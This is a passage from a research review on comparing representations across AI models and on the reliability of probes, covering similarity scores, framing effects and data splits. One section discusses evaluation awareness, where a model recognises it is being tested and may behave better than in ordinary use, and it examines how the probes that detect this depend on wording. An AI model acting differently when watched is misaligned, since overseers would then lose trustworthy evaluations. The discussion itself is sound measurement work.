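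This score provided the main evidence for the best-known claim about agreement between models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whether they learn from text, images or other data. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

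One study took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each image with those of its caption. It tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, but the agreement was modest. For one typical pair of models the score was 0.135, which means an image and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours expected by chance.

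### Calibrating against mismatched pairs

Some of the apparent convergence could come from the method. More capable models tend to be wider, which raises uncorrected CKA, and they also tend to have more layers. A 12-layer vision model and a 32-layer language model have 384 pairs of layers to compare, while models with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920. If only the highest score is kept, it is more likely to be high by chance when there are 1,920 scores than when there are 384.

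Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by running the whole procedure on mismatched data. They paired the images with captions at random, recalculated the score for every combination of layers, kept the highest, and repeated this 200 times. Roughly the top 5% of these chance results lie above a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

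calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. With a threshold of 0.50, a CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models increasingly place the same items near each other, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement. They called this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

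### From 1,024 items to 15 million

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is the nearest 1% of the set. In such a sparse set, an image's nearest neighbours may not resemble it much, and two models may agree only because nothing closer is available. If the set contains only a few cars, for instance, both models will probably place them together.

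To test how the number of items affects similarity scores, researchers kept the original 1,024 pairs but looked for their neighbours in two much larger collections, one with a million pairs from Wikipedia and the other with 15 million from the web. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours compared | Score among 1,024 pairs | Score among 15 million pairs |
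|---|---|---|
| 10 nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| Nearest only | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The score remained stable when k, the number of nearest items compared, was kept at 1% of the collection's size. For the collection of 15 million items, k is 150,000.

Two models that agree only on categories would produce this pattern. With 1,000 items in 100 equal categories, each item has nine others in its category. If both models group the categories perfectly but arrange the items within them at random, the score for k = 9 is 1. With a million items in the same 100 categories, each item has 9,999 others in its category. An item's nine nearest neighbours in one model will then rarely include any of its nine nearest in the other, so the score drops to 0.0009. Raising k to 9,999 brings it back to 1. The models are as similar as before, but with k = 9, a high score on the larger set requires much finer agreement.

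In a large enough collection, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe the same make of car in a different pose. The two neighbours then don't match, even though both are reasonable.

The test gets harder for any two models as the collection grows, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same type. The score for the single nearest neighbour stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Scores for same-type pairs fell by at most a factor of two, while scores for images and text fell by a factor of about fifty. This control shows that the score can stay high in a large collection if two models arrange items alike.

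With 15 million items, the remaining agreement between images and text, a score of 0.008, is about 12,000 times the chance level. But only one neighbour in 125 is shared, and the matches in Koepke and colleagues' examples were mostly near-duplicates of the same image. The drop also appeared with other models, with newly chosen layers and with captions of about 500 words. Adding several captions per image lowered the score too, but Koepke and colleagues treat that as a flaw in the score, since one image can have many good captions.

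The trend with capability also held only at a coarse scale. In the collection of a million pairs, stronger language models no longer scored clearly higher for k = 10, though they still did when k was 1% of the collection. Even in the original set of 1,024, recent language models haven't continued the upward trend when capability is measured by reasoning tests, though the trend partly continues with some older tests of language prediction and common sense.

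Koepke and colleagues therefore disagree with Gröger and colleagues about what survived calibration. The "local" agreement involved the nearest 1% of a small set, which they regard as agreement on broad categories. I think they are right about the scale, 

since none of the calibrated results tested anything finer.

Their experiments on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, only partly support this reading. Agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, which depends mostly on the few directions with the most variance. It was 51% to 58% when measured with RSA, which ranks all the distances. RSA was 0.75 with only the three main directions and 0.55 with all of them. But within single categories, RSA reached 77% to 85% of the level for two vision models. This suggests that with detailed captions,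 vision and language models agree on some of the finer ordering, though they rarely have the same nearest neighbours.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to work out what converges. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, noticed that earlier comparisons had mixed up two questions. CKA covers the whole set and uses distances, while the nearest-neighbour score covers small neighbourhoods and ignores distances. They therefore added a score that covers the whole set without using distances. For each model, they joined all the items in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects them, and counted the links that two models shared.

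On the same 1,024 images and captions, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability. You and colleagues then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At a setting where a 10% difference in length removes about 60% of a link's weight, the tree score fell to 35% of its original value and the nearest-neighbour score fell to 39%. The trend with capability also flattened, which is more informative than the drop in scores because a stricter rule inevitably lowers them. They concluded that models converge on which items belong next to each other, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the items are.

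Shi and colleagues doubt that the similarity is global. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of those shared by the trees of a vision model and a language model. The tree score therefore adds little to the nearest-neighbour score.

They also repeated the test of set size, using 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. With k = 10, the median score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The slopes they report imply the following effect of using ten times as many items:

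| Models compared | Share of the score that remains |
|---|---|
| Two training runs of one small language model | 98% |
| Two vision models | 62% |
| A vision model and a language model | 27% |
| Unrelated models | 10% |

When k was the same fraction of the set size n, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were nearly equal, whatever the size of the set. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale. This is compatible with the findings of Koepke and colleagues. It also means scores from sets of different sizes are comparable only if k covers the same share of each set.

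Their objection to the calibration is more serious. The layers with the highest effective dimension set the threshold for the best CKA score, even if other layers match better. As models get larger, that threshold can rise faster than the score. In the LLaMA family, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. With only three sizes, this is weak evidence by itself. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families they tested.

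So the loss of the CKA trend is poor evidence against convergence in the overall arrangement, and whether the arrangement converges remains an open question. Debiased CKA is a safer choice because its baseline is zero for every layer, and calibration changed its trends by at most 0.06. Preprocessing can matter even more than calibration. For the BLOOMZ models, leaving out a step that limits extreme values changed the CKA trend at the middle layer from 0.70 to −1.00.

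Models can also contain much the same information in different arrangements. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) studied image models applied to two telescope surveys of the same 16,384 objects. On held-out objects, the score for ten neighbours was 0.022, against a chance level of 0.003. Fitting a linear map from one survey's vectors to the other's raised it to 0.042. The mapped score also increased faster with model size than the unmapped score. Larger models seem easier to translate between, which can happen without them arranging the objects in the same way.

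### Neighbours on a short word list

The Swadesh list of 100 words has only four for animals: "fish", "bird", "dog" and "louse". If "bird" is the nearest neighbour of "dog" in two models, this may show little more than that both models group familiar animals together. The 5,000 nouns that Schiekiera and colleagues used include words much closer in meaning to "dog", so a shared nearest neighbour there would be stronger evidence that the models represent "dog" similarly.

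A smaller k can't solve this. On a list of 101 words, a single neighbour is already 1% of the other words, the same share as in the original test of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A finer test needs more words, particularly more words of the same kind. A researcher with a few thousand words could calculate the score for random subsets of increasing size, such as 100, 300 and 1,000. If the score falls as the subsets grow when k is fixed, but holds steady when k is a fixed share of the subset, the models mostly share broad categories.

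A high similarity score on a sparse word list, if it is well above the chance level for that list, is good evidence that two models group words into similar broad categories, but it can't show whether they agree on finer distinctions, such as "dog" being closer to "wolf" than to "fox".

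## How the surrounding text changes the result

Researchers have to choose what text to put around each word, even with a long word list, because the same word gets a different vector in a different sentence.

### Why a word has no single vector

*Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that a Transformer represents each word with a static vector, which enters the first layer, and a contextual vector, which depends on the surrounding text.

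*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measures how much a word's vector changes with context. One measure is the average cosine between the word's vectors in different sentences, which is 1 if context makes no difference. Another is the share of the variance in those vectors that a single principal component explains, which limits how well any one vector could replace them all. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that static vectors explain less than 5% of the variance in BERT.

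Some of this movement comes from ambiguity. Suppose a model represents "bank" as (1, 0) in sentences about money and (0, 1) in sentences about rivers. The average over 50 sentences, 40 of them about money, is (0.8, 0.2). The Turkish word "banka" has only the financial meaning, so its vector is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with the average for "bank" is 0.97. If 25 of the 50 sentences are about rivers, the similarity drops to 0.71, although the model is the same.

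Grammar moves the vector too. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, and Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, asked whether its vector as a verb is just a part for "walk" plus a part for verbs. They split the average vector for word i in class c into

M(i, c) = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i, c)

This has the same form as Mathewson's split into concepts and languages. μ is the overall average, α belongs to the word, β belongs to the class, and γ is the remainder. All six pretrained Transformers had a γ part, and it grew across the layers. Subtracting the average effect of being a verb therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of grammar from "walk". Small networks often developed a γ part even when trained on an artificial language without one, though it was tiny (a median of 0.6% of the representation in the widest networks).

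### Words in several pieces

In a model that generates text, each token receives information only from the tokens before it. GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into three tokens, so the vector for the first, "ling", can't contain anything about the other two. Averaging the three vectors gives this one a third of the weight. Using only the last token's vector avoids that, but then the result depends heavily on a single token.

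A text-generating model's representation of a word depends only on that word and the ones before it, so in the carrier sentence "I saw a bank near the river", "river" can't influence "bank". It does influence "bank" in an encoder such as BERT or the one in NLLB-200, where attention runs in both directions. The same sentence can therefore settle the meaning of "bank" in an encoder but leave it ambiguous in a text-generating model.

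Shani and colleagues compared several ways of combining tokens in eight models and found that averaging over the word's own tokens was the most consistent. The number of tokens can still matter. *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content* (2024) found that, among words BERT had to split, similarity scores tended to be more accurate for those with more tokens, the opposite of the hypothesis it tested. When a word had few tokens, the first one had a large effect on the average.

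### Bare words, one sentence or many

| Input | What it adds | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | No influence from other words | The intended sense and, in some models, the word's identity |
| One carrier sentence | The same setting for every item | How much the result depends on that sentence |
| An average over natural sentences | The word's ordinary range of uses | Differences between senses |

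Testing a word with no surrounding text can affect the result, because the first position in the input is unusual. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) used bare words to compare thirteen models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary set off extremely large activations when they come first. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that after a certain layer the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the input, so two unrelated words could look nearly identical. Many models put a special start marker in front of the text, which takes the first position and largely avoids the problem, but researchers have to check that it is there.

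In a multilingual study, translating the carrier sentence can change the form of the tested word in some languages. Russian "voda" (water), for example, becomes "vodu" after "I saw". Keeping the sentence in English avoids this, but in Mathewson's study it also hid most of the difference between languages.

Tikhomirova and Wulff compared all three kinds of input for their 58 word properties. Moving from bare words to words in context raised the share of variance that a probe could predict by about 11 percentage points, and every property improved. Averaging over 50 natural sentences did only slightly better than using the single question "What is the meaning of the word…?", which they suggest may be enough for large studies. The choice of input also affected where in the network a property seemed to be, with sharper and later peaks for bare words. Overall, this choice mattered about as much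 as the choice of model.

Schiekiera and colleagues found closer agreement between models with fixed prompts than when they averaged over 50 sentences. They correlated each model's similarities among 5,000 nouns with the average similarities in the other seven models. The correlation was 0.79 to 0.80 with fixed prompts and 0.57 with averaging. The layer that best matched the model's own word choices also moved, from about 30% of the way through the network to about 72%. They suggest that averaging dilutes the word's representation by mixing senses and topics.

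These findings are compatible, because a vector can contain more readable information about a word and still be less similar across models. But a researcher who wants to know how far models agree would get a much more favourable answer from a fixed prompt. I would report both figures, 

since each describes a real way of using the words.

Directions also depend on the surrounding text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from false ones. They presented each statement either alone or after a question asking whether it was correct. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular, while differently worded questions gave very similar directions.

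### One test, 36 framings

The most thorough measurement of wording effects concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Tests are misleading if a model behaves better during them than in ordinary use. To detect this awareness, researchers take the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest ordinary use, then check how well this direction separates other prompts of the two kinds.

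Two studies reached different conclusions about the effect of model size. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found a stronger signal in larger models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no consistent trend. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest. AUROC is the probability that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

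Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested whether wording alone could produce both trends. The study has six introductions that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, which combine into 36 pairs of framings. The task text inside them is identical to the byte, so only the framing can make the directions differ. The score is the one used in this line of work:

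score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

Noël calculated it on 400 prompts from an existing dataset, mainly for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The table pairs one test framing, a trial that an oversight team is watching, with three framings of ordinary use. The correlations are with the logarithm of the parameter count.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
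|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request from an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the agent framing would conclude that awareness grows with size, while one using the private chat would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive in 21 and negative in 15, ranging from −0.988 to +0.939.

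A correlation based on four models could easily be noise, so Noël split the 400 prompts in half and recalculated each framing pair's slope on both halves. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, which implies a reliability of about 0.874 for the full set. The slopes therefore do not depend much on which of the prompts are used, but they could still depend on the choice of models, because both halves used the same four.

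The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same framing pair but different items had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. This comparison covered ten models from four families. Using only the last token instead of an average over tokens gave similar cosines (0.98 and 0.35).

The first figure is so high partly because of the design. If an activation is roughly a framing part f plus a task part t, then

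(f_test + t) − (f_use + t) = f_test − f_use

The task cancels out, so the direction from a single item has a cosine of 0.9925 with the full direction. In Manek's set of contrasting prompts, where the items vary in wording, the single-item cosine was only 0.138, so the choice of items can matter for other directions.

### Why more items can't repair it

Noël then used generalisability theory, the source of the coefficient G described earlier, to divide the variance in the scores. Consistent differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of it. A much larger part came from framings that favoured some models over others. The smallest model had the highest score under 11 of the 36 pairs, and the largest model had the highest score under 14.

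Suppose model A scores 0.20 under one framing and 0.14 under another, while model B scores 0.14 and 0.20. Both average 0.17, but a test that used only one framing would put A or B ahead, depending on the framing. Using a million prompts with that framing would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not show that the models are equal on average.

In the Qwen2.5 data, some framings and some items favoured particular models, and the variance from this effect was 13.4 times as large for framings as for items. With one framing pair and one sample of items, G was 0.018. Using unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while using unlimited framings with the study's own number of items would raise it to 0.541.

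Researchers often aim for a G of 0.80. With the model differences that Noël measured, adding framings alone never gets there, because the items then become the limit. Even with unlimited items, the figure of 0.021 implies that a study would need

(1/0.021 − 1) / (1/0.80 − 1) ≈ 186 framings

Noël's main estimate of about nine test framings makes the more generous assumption that models really differ as much as published scores suggest. Manek's scores for the same four models span 0.102, compared with 0.023 for Noël's scores averaged over framings. A spread 4.4 times as wide means roughly 20 times the variance, which reduces the number of framings needed from 186 to nine or ten. But part of the published spread presumably comes from the wording the study happened to use, so nine looks like a minimum. Treating the two sides of each pair as separate samples increases the number needed to 56.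 In another model family, OLMo-2, the measured differences between models were large enough for ten framings to suffice.

Details that papers rarely report also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fit the published description but differed in choices such as which tokens to average and how to encode line breaks. When the choice of version was included in the variance analysis, it accounted for 27.5% of the total, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

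In a word-list study, the carrier sentence serves as the framing. Using ten carriers instead of one for 101 words in 135 languages would take 136,350 inputs, a modest amount of computation. Most of the effort would go into writing sentences that work in every language. Researchers should put each word in every carrier, so that they can separate the effects of words and sentences, and should publish the results for each carrier alongside the average.

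### What the test prompts give away

Using more framings doesn't help if the test prompts differ from the others in some irrelevant way. In the dataset that all three studies used, the prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the others are real user requests. Noël trained a simple classifier that used only how often each word appears. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, relying on words such as "choices" for the tests and "write" for the user requests. Prompt length alone gave 0.595.

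The classifier's result means that any direction related to the format of a prompt can score well. In a control task with randomly flipped labels, meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores. The classifier had seen labelled examples from this dataset and the directions had not, so its result doesn't show that counting words works better than reading activations.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested the effect of format directly in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual requests, classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the structure, had almost no effect.

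Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so it could no longer rely on format, and the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. But the training and test prompts came from the same four collections, so the probe may have learned to recognise the collections, for example by traces of the AI system that did the rewriting. A word-list study runs a similar risk if nouns appear in "I saw a ___" and verbs in "I want to ___", because a probe could then tell nouns from verbs by the surrounding words.

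### How far the figures carry over

Noël's main figures come from only four models in one family. Repeating the experiment with two other families gave the same general pattern but quite different magnitudes:

| Family | Models | Range of correlations with size | Variance due to the model | Framing-by-model variance relative to item-by-model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 0.8% | 13.4 times |
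| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 3.2% | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 13.1% | 2.1 times |

Every family had both positive and negative correlations, but 83% were positive for OLMo-2, compared with 58% for Qwen2.5. The 0.8% figure is therefore not a general estimate of how much the model matters.

The 36 pairs are also a designed set rather than a sample of the framings researchers use, and more varied framings would produce more variance. Noël replies that the correlations from both published studies fall inside the range. This is weak reassurance, because a range from nearly −1 to nearly +1 would contain almost any correlation. A better test would be to collect framings from many research groups and measure how much the scores vary across them.

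In some measurements, the model matters at least as much as the prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. The model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality and the prompt for 36%. For the number of ideas, the figures were 51% and 4%. These models came from many companies and differed much more than four sizes of Qwen2.5, which probably explains part of the contrast. The study also measured answers instead of activations, which may explain some of the rest.

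Noël also re-examined the two published studies. Manek had reported that the layer with the strongest signal moves earlier in larger models. But neighbouring layers score so similarly that resampling the prompts typically moved the strongest layer across 26% of the network, and in one case 83%. Manek's claim may be true, but the position of the strongest layer is too unstable to establish it.

Chaudhary and colleagues' scaling result held up better. Larger models have a chance advantage because they have more layers, but subtracting it reduced the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. This correction does not account for framing, and testing other framings would mean running all 15 models again. Chaudhary and colleagues found that one model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

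The researchers had also left out the Qwen models, partly because of reports that these had seen benchmark questions in training. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen2.5 models outscored the large ones under exactly half of the framing pairs, so an odd trend in that family needn't come from contaminated training data. Two of the released score files also seem to have their layers and prompts swapped, and whether the published relationship with model size is positive or negative depends on which arrangement the researchers intended.

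## Do probes and directions work on new items and datasets?

A probe can score well on a study's own items and still fail on new ones. It may have memorised words that occur in both the training and test data, relied on a surface cue (as Devbunova's first probe relied on the format of the prompts), or learned a direction that works only within one collection of texts. How researchers divide their items into training and test sets affects which of these failures they notice.

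### Splitting at random and splitting by word

A researcher could put each of 100 nouns into 10 sentences, record the 1,000 activations, and label each noun "red" or "blue" by coin toss. The labels are random, so no probe could predict a new noun's label better than chance.

Suppose a dataset has 100 nouns in ten sentences each, and a noun's activations are nearly the same in all ten. If a researcher picks 200 of the 1,000 activations at random as the test set, each noun in it will also have about eight activations in the training set. The probe then only has to memorise each noun's label, which is easy with so few nouns. If the researcher instead holds out 20 nouns with all their sentences, memorising the labels of the other 80 doesn't help the probe classify them.

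| Split | Training set | Test set | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800 activations | 200 activations of the same nouns | Nearly 100% |
| By word | 800 activations of 80 nouns | 200 activations of 20 new nouns | 50% |

The second test set is effectively a sample of 20 nouns, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.25/20), or 11 percentage points. A single split by word could easily give an accuracy of 40% or 60%. Repeating the split until every noun has been in the test set once reduces the standard deviation to about 5 points.

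With real labels, a probe's score reflects both memorisation and real structure. If a probe for living things scores 97% with a random split and 80% with a split by word, only the 80% measures its accuracy on new words. A longer list leaves less room for memorisation. A linear probe can fit random labels perfectly for up to about twice as many words as there are values in an activation, so 5,000 nouns are enough to prevent a perfect fit with 1,024 values but not with 4,096.

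### The same mistake with brain recordings

Neuroscientists often use a language model's activations to predict the brain activity of people who read or hear the same text. The accuracy on held-out text is the model's brain score. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared the brain scores of 43 models. GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, scored highest, and in one dataset it explained all the variance not due to measurement noise. They took their results as evidence that the brain also processes language by predicting what comes next.

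*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three datasets. In the main one, people in a brain scanner read passages of three or four sentences. The earlier study had split the sentences at random into training and test sets, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from its own passage in the training set. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring scans resemble each other whatever the sentences mean. The passage therefore plays the same role as the noun in the coin-toss example.

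To measure the effect, they built a predictor that contains no information about language, only which sentences belong to the same passage and how close together they are. With random splits, it beat GPT2-XL. It also accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Holding out whole passages almost reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layer scores from the two kinds of split. A random split can therefore inflate the scores and change which layer looks most like the brain.

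Even with whole passages held out, three simple features (a sentence's length, its position in the passage and one fixed vector per word) accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained.

The group then tested many more models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026). The link between brain scores and skill at predicting the next word disappeared among models that take context into account. They limit this conclusion to the three datasets, and note that studies with longer stories and more data often find such a link. Eight studies had made the mistake of using random splits, and only one of them clearly said so. Among 28 studies of other brain data, they found only one that had made this mistake.

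The reviewer in *Open reviews* (2025), who had read an earlier draft, agreed about the splits but called the three datasets unusual and worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. The reviewer recommended stricter tests, such as having no words in common between training and test data. The reviewer also pointed out a smaller leak, because the group had standardised the activations using all the samples before splitting them. Centring a word list on the average of all its words has the same flaw, which researchers can avoid by averaging only the training words.

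### Control tasks and selectivity

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang turned random labels into a standard check. In their control tasks, each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and researchers train the same kind of probe to predict it. Only memorisation can produce a good score. They then calculate

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

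Suppose a linear probe scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task, while a small neural network used as a probe scores 96% and 92%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 25 points for the linear probe and 4 points for the network. The network's accuracy on the real task is slightly higher, but it is weaker evidence about the language model because the network can learn almost any labels for these words.

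Selectivity measures how much a probe could memorise, which may be more than it did memorise on the real task. It also depends on test words having appeared in training, because if they are all new, accuracy on the control task falls to chance and selectivity is just the real-task accuracy above chance.

A control task also fails to detect cues that carry over to new words. Many English nouns end in "-ness", and a probe that detects this ending will correctly classify "sadness" even if the word was not in its training data. The control task's random labels do not depend on a word's ending, so selectivity would still be high.

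### What the text alone gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checks for surface cues much as Noël did, by predicting the labels from simple features of the text, such as counts of letter sequences. The resulting score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between the two. A probe's score then becomes

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

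A probe that scores 0.90 closes 80% of the gap between a floor of 0.50 and a ceiling of 1, but none of the gap if the floor is 0.90.

Garg applied this to several well-known results, including Gurnee and Tegmark's 2024 report that Llama 2 represents the locations of places. Letter sequences in the names alone explain 61% of the variance in location worldwide, presumably because names from the same region look alike. The published probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above this baseline, so the result largely holds. For places within New York City, however, the baseline was 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, which is no evidence that the model represents locations within the city beyond what can be predicted from the names.

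Probes for a user's age, gender, education and social status were right 94% to 98% of the time, but predictions from word and letter sequences in the conversations were right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations came from role-play written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy on them can't show whether the model represents the attributes.

Floors and ceilings also matter when a probe does worse on new data. Garg trained small Transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, and probed them for a statistic that the calculation needs. On a different kind of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. That data also contained less information about the statistic, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of headroom was (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01), or 0.78, before the change and 0.82 after it, so the representation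 had not got worse. Researchers rarely know the ceiling for natural text. Garg sets it to 1 for the published language-model probes, which can only lower their share of headroom.

### Holding out words, categories and datasets

What researchers leave out of the training data determines which claim a good score supports:

| Held out | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Some sentences for each word | The probe works for these words in new sentences |
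| Some words | It works for similar words from the same source |
| A whole category, such as all animals | It works for kinds of words that it wasn't trained on |
| A whole dataset | It doesn't depend on how one team collected the items |

In a multilingual study, training on "water" and testing on Turkish "su" tests a new language but not a new concept. Testing water as a new concept in Mathewson's data would require holding out the words for it in all 135 languages.

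### One neuron, several meanings

Work on BERT showed the need for several datasets. Researchers often interpret a neuron (one of the values in an activation) by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with 624,712 sentences from four collections in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking out objects, such as a business card from a pocket. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have come away with a convincing but wrong account of the neuron.

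Pairs of annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But they saw one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is special. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

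The explanation involves three ways in which a model might arrange a concept such as mathematics:

- With a global direction, sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves along the direction from any starting point.
- A dataset-level direction does this only in the region where the sentences of one dataset lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept increases.

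BERT's activations for the four collections lie in largely separate regions, and similar sentences cluster within each region. Within a collection, the sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other, but the cluster is different in each collection.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for global directions. They sorted each collection's sentences into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The trend was the same in all four collections for only 1.6% of combinations. That is still far more than the 0.06% expected if the collections were unrelated, so some global directions probably exist. The words with the most consistent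 trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", rather than words tied to a specific concept such as song titles.

### Two datasets, two sets of labels

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a similar problem in an image model that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They used an existing method that labels each neuron with the objects its activations overlap with most in a collection of annotated photographs, either ADE20k or Pascal. The method labelled neuron 239 a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

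The paper's appendix reports very different labels for 69 of 123 neurons, though its main text gives 60. By either count, about half the labels depended on the photographs. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the method's threshold for both labels, so few of them seem to respond to two things.

The photographs in Pascal and ADE20k differ a good deal. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed instead of the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to those the model was trained on.

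They also trained probes for 32 concepts on each of the two collections. The probes worked well on the collections they were trained on, with an average AUROC of about 0.9, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

### A direction for truth

Researchers have tested the truth direction on new datasets more thoroughly than most other directions. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, and the probes could classify statements about a subject they had not been trained on. Marks and Tegmark then compiled datasets of short, unambiguous statements, including statements about which country a city is in, negated statements, number comparisons and translations of Spanish words. They found that the activations for true and false statements separate along a direction, and that a direction learned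 from one dataset often works on another.

On the number comparisons, Garg's classifier that sees only the wording is right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe's success within those sets means little. But when Garg trained that classifier on the number comparisons and tested it on the translations, it scored 49%, which is chance, while the published probes scored 97%. Wording can't explain the probes' score, so it is good evidence that the model represents something the two topics share.

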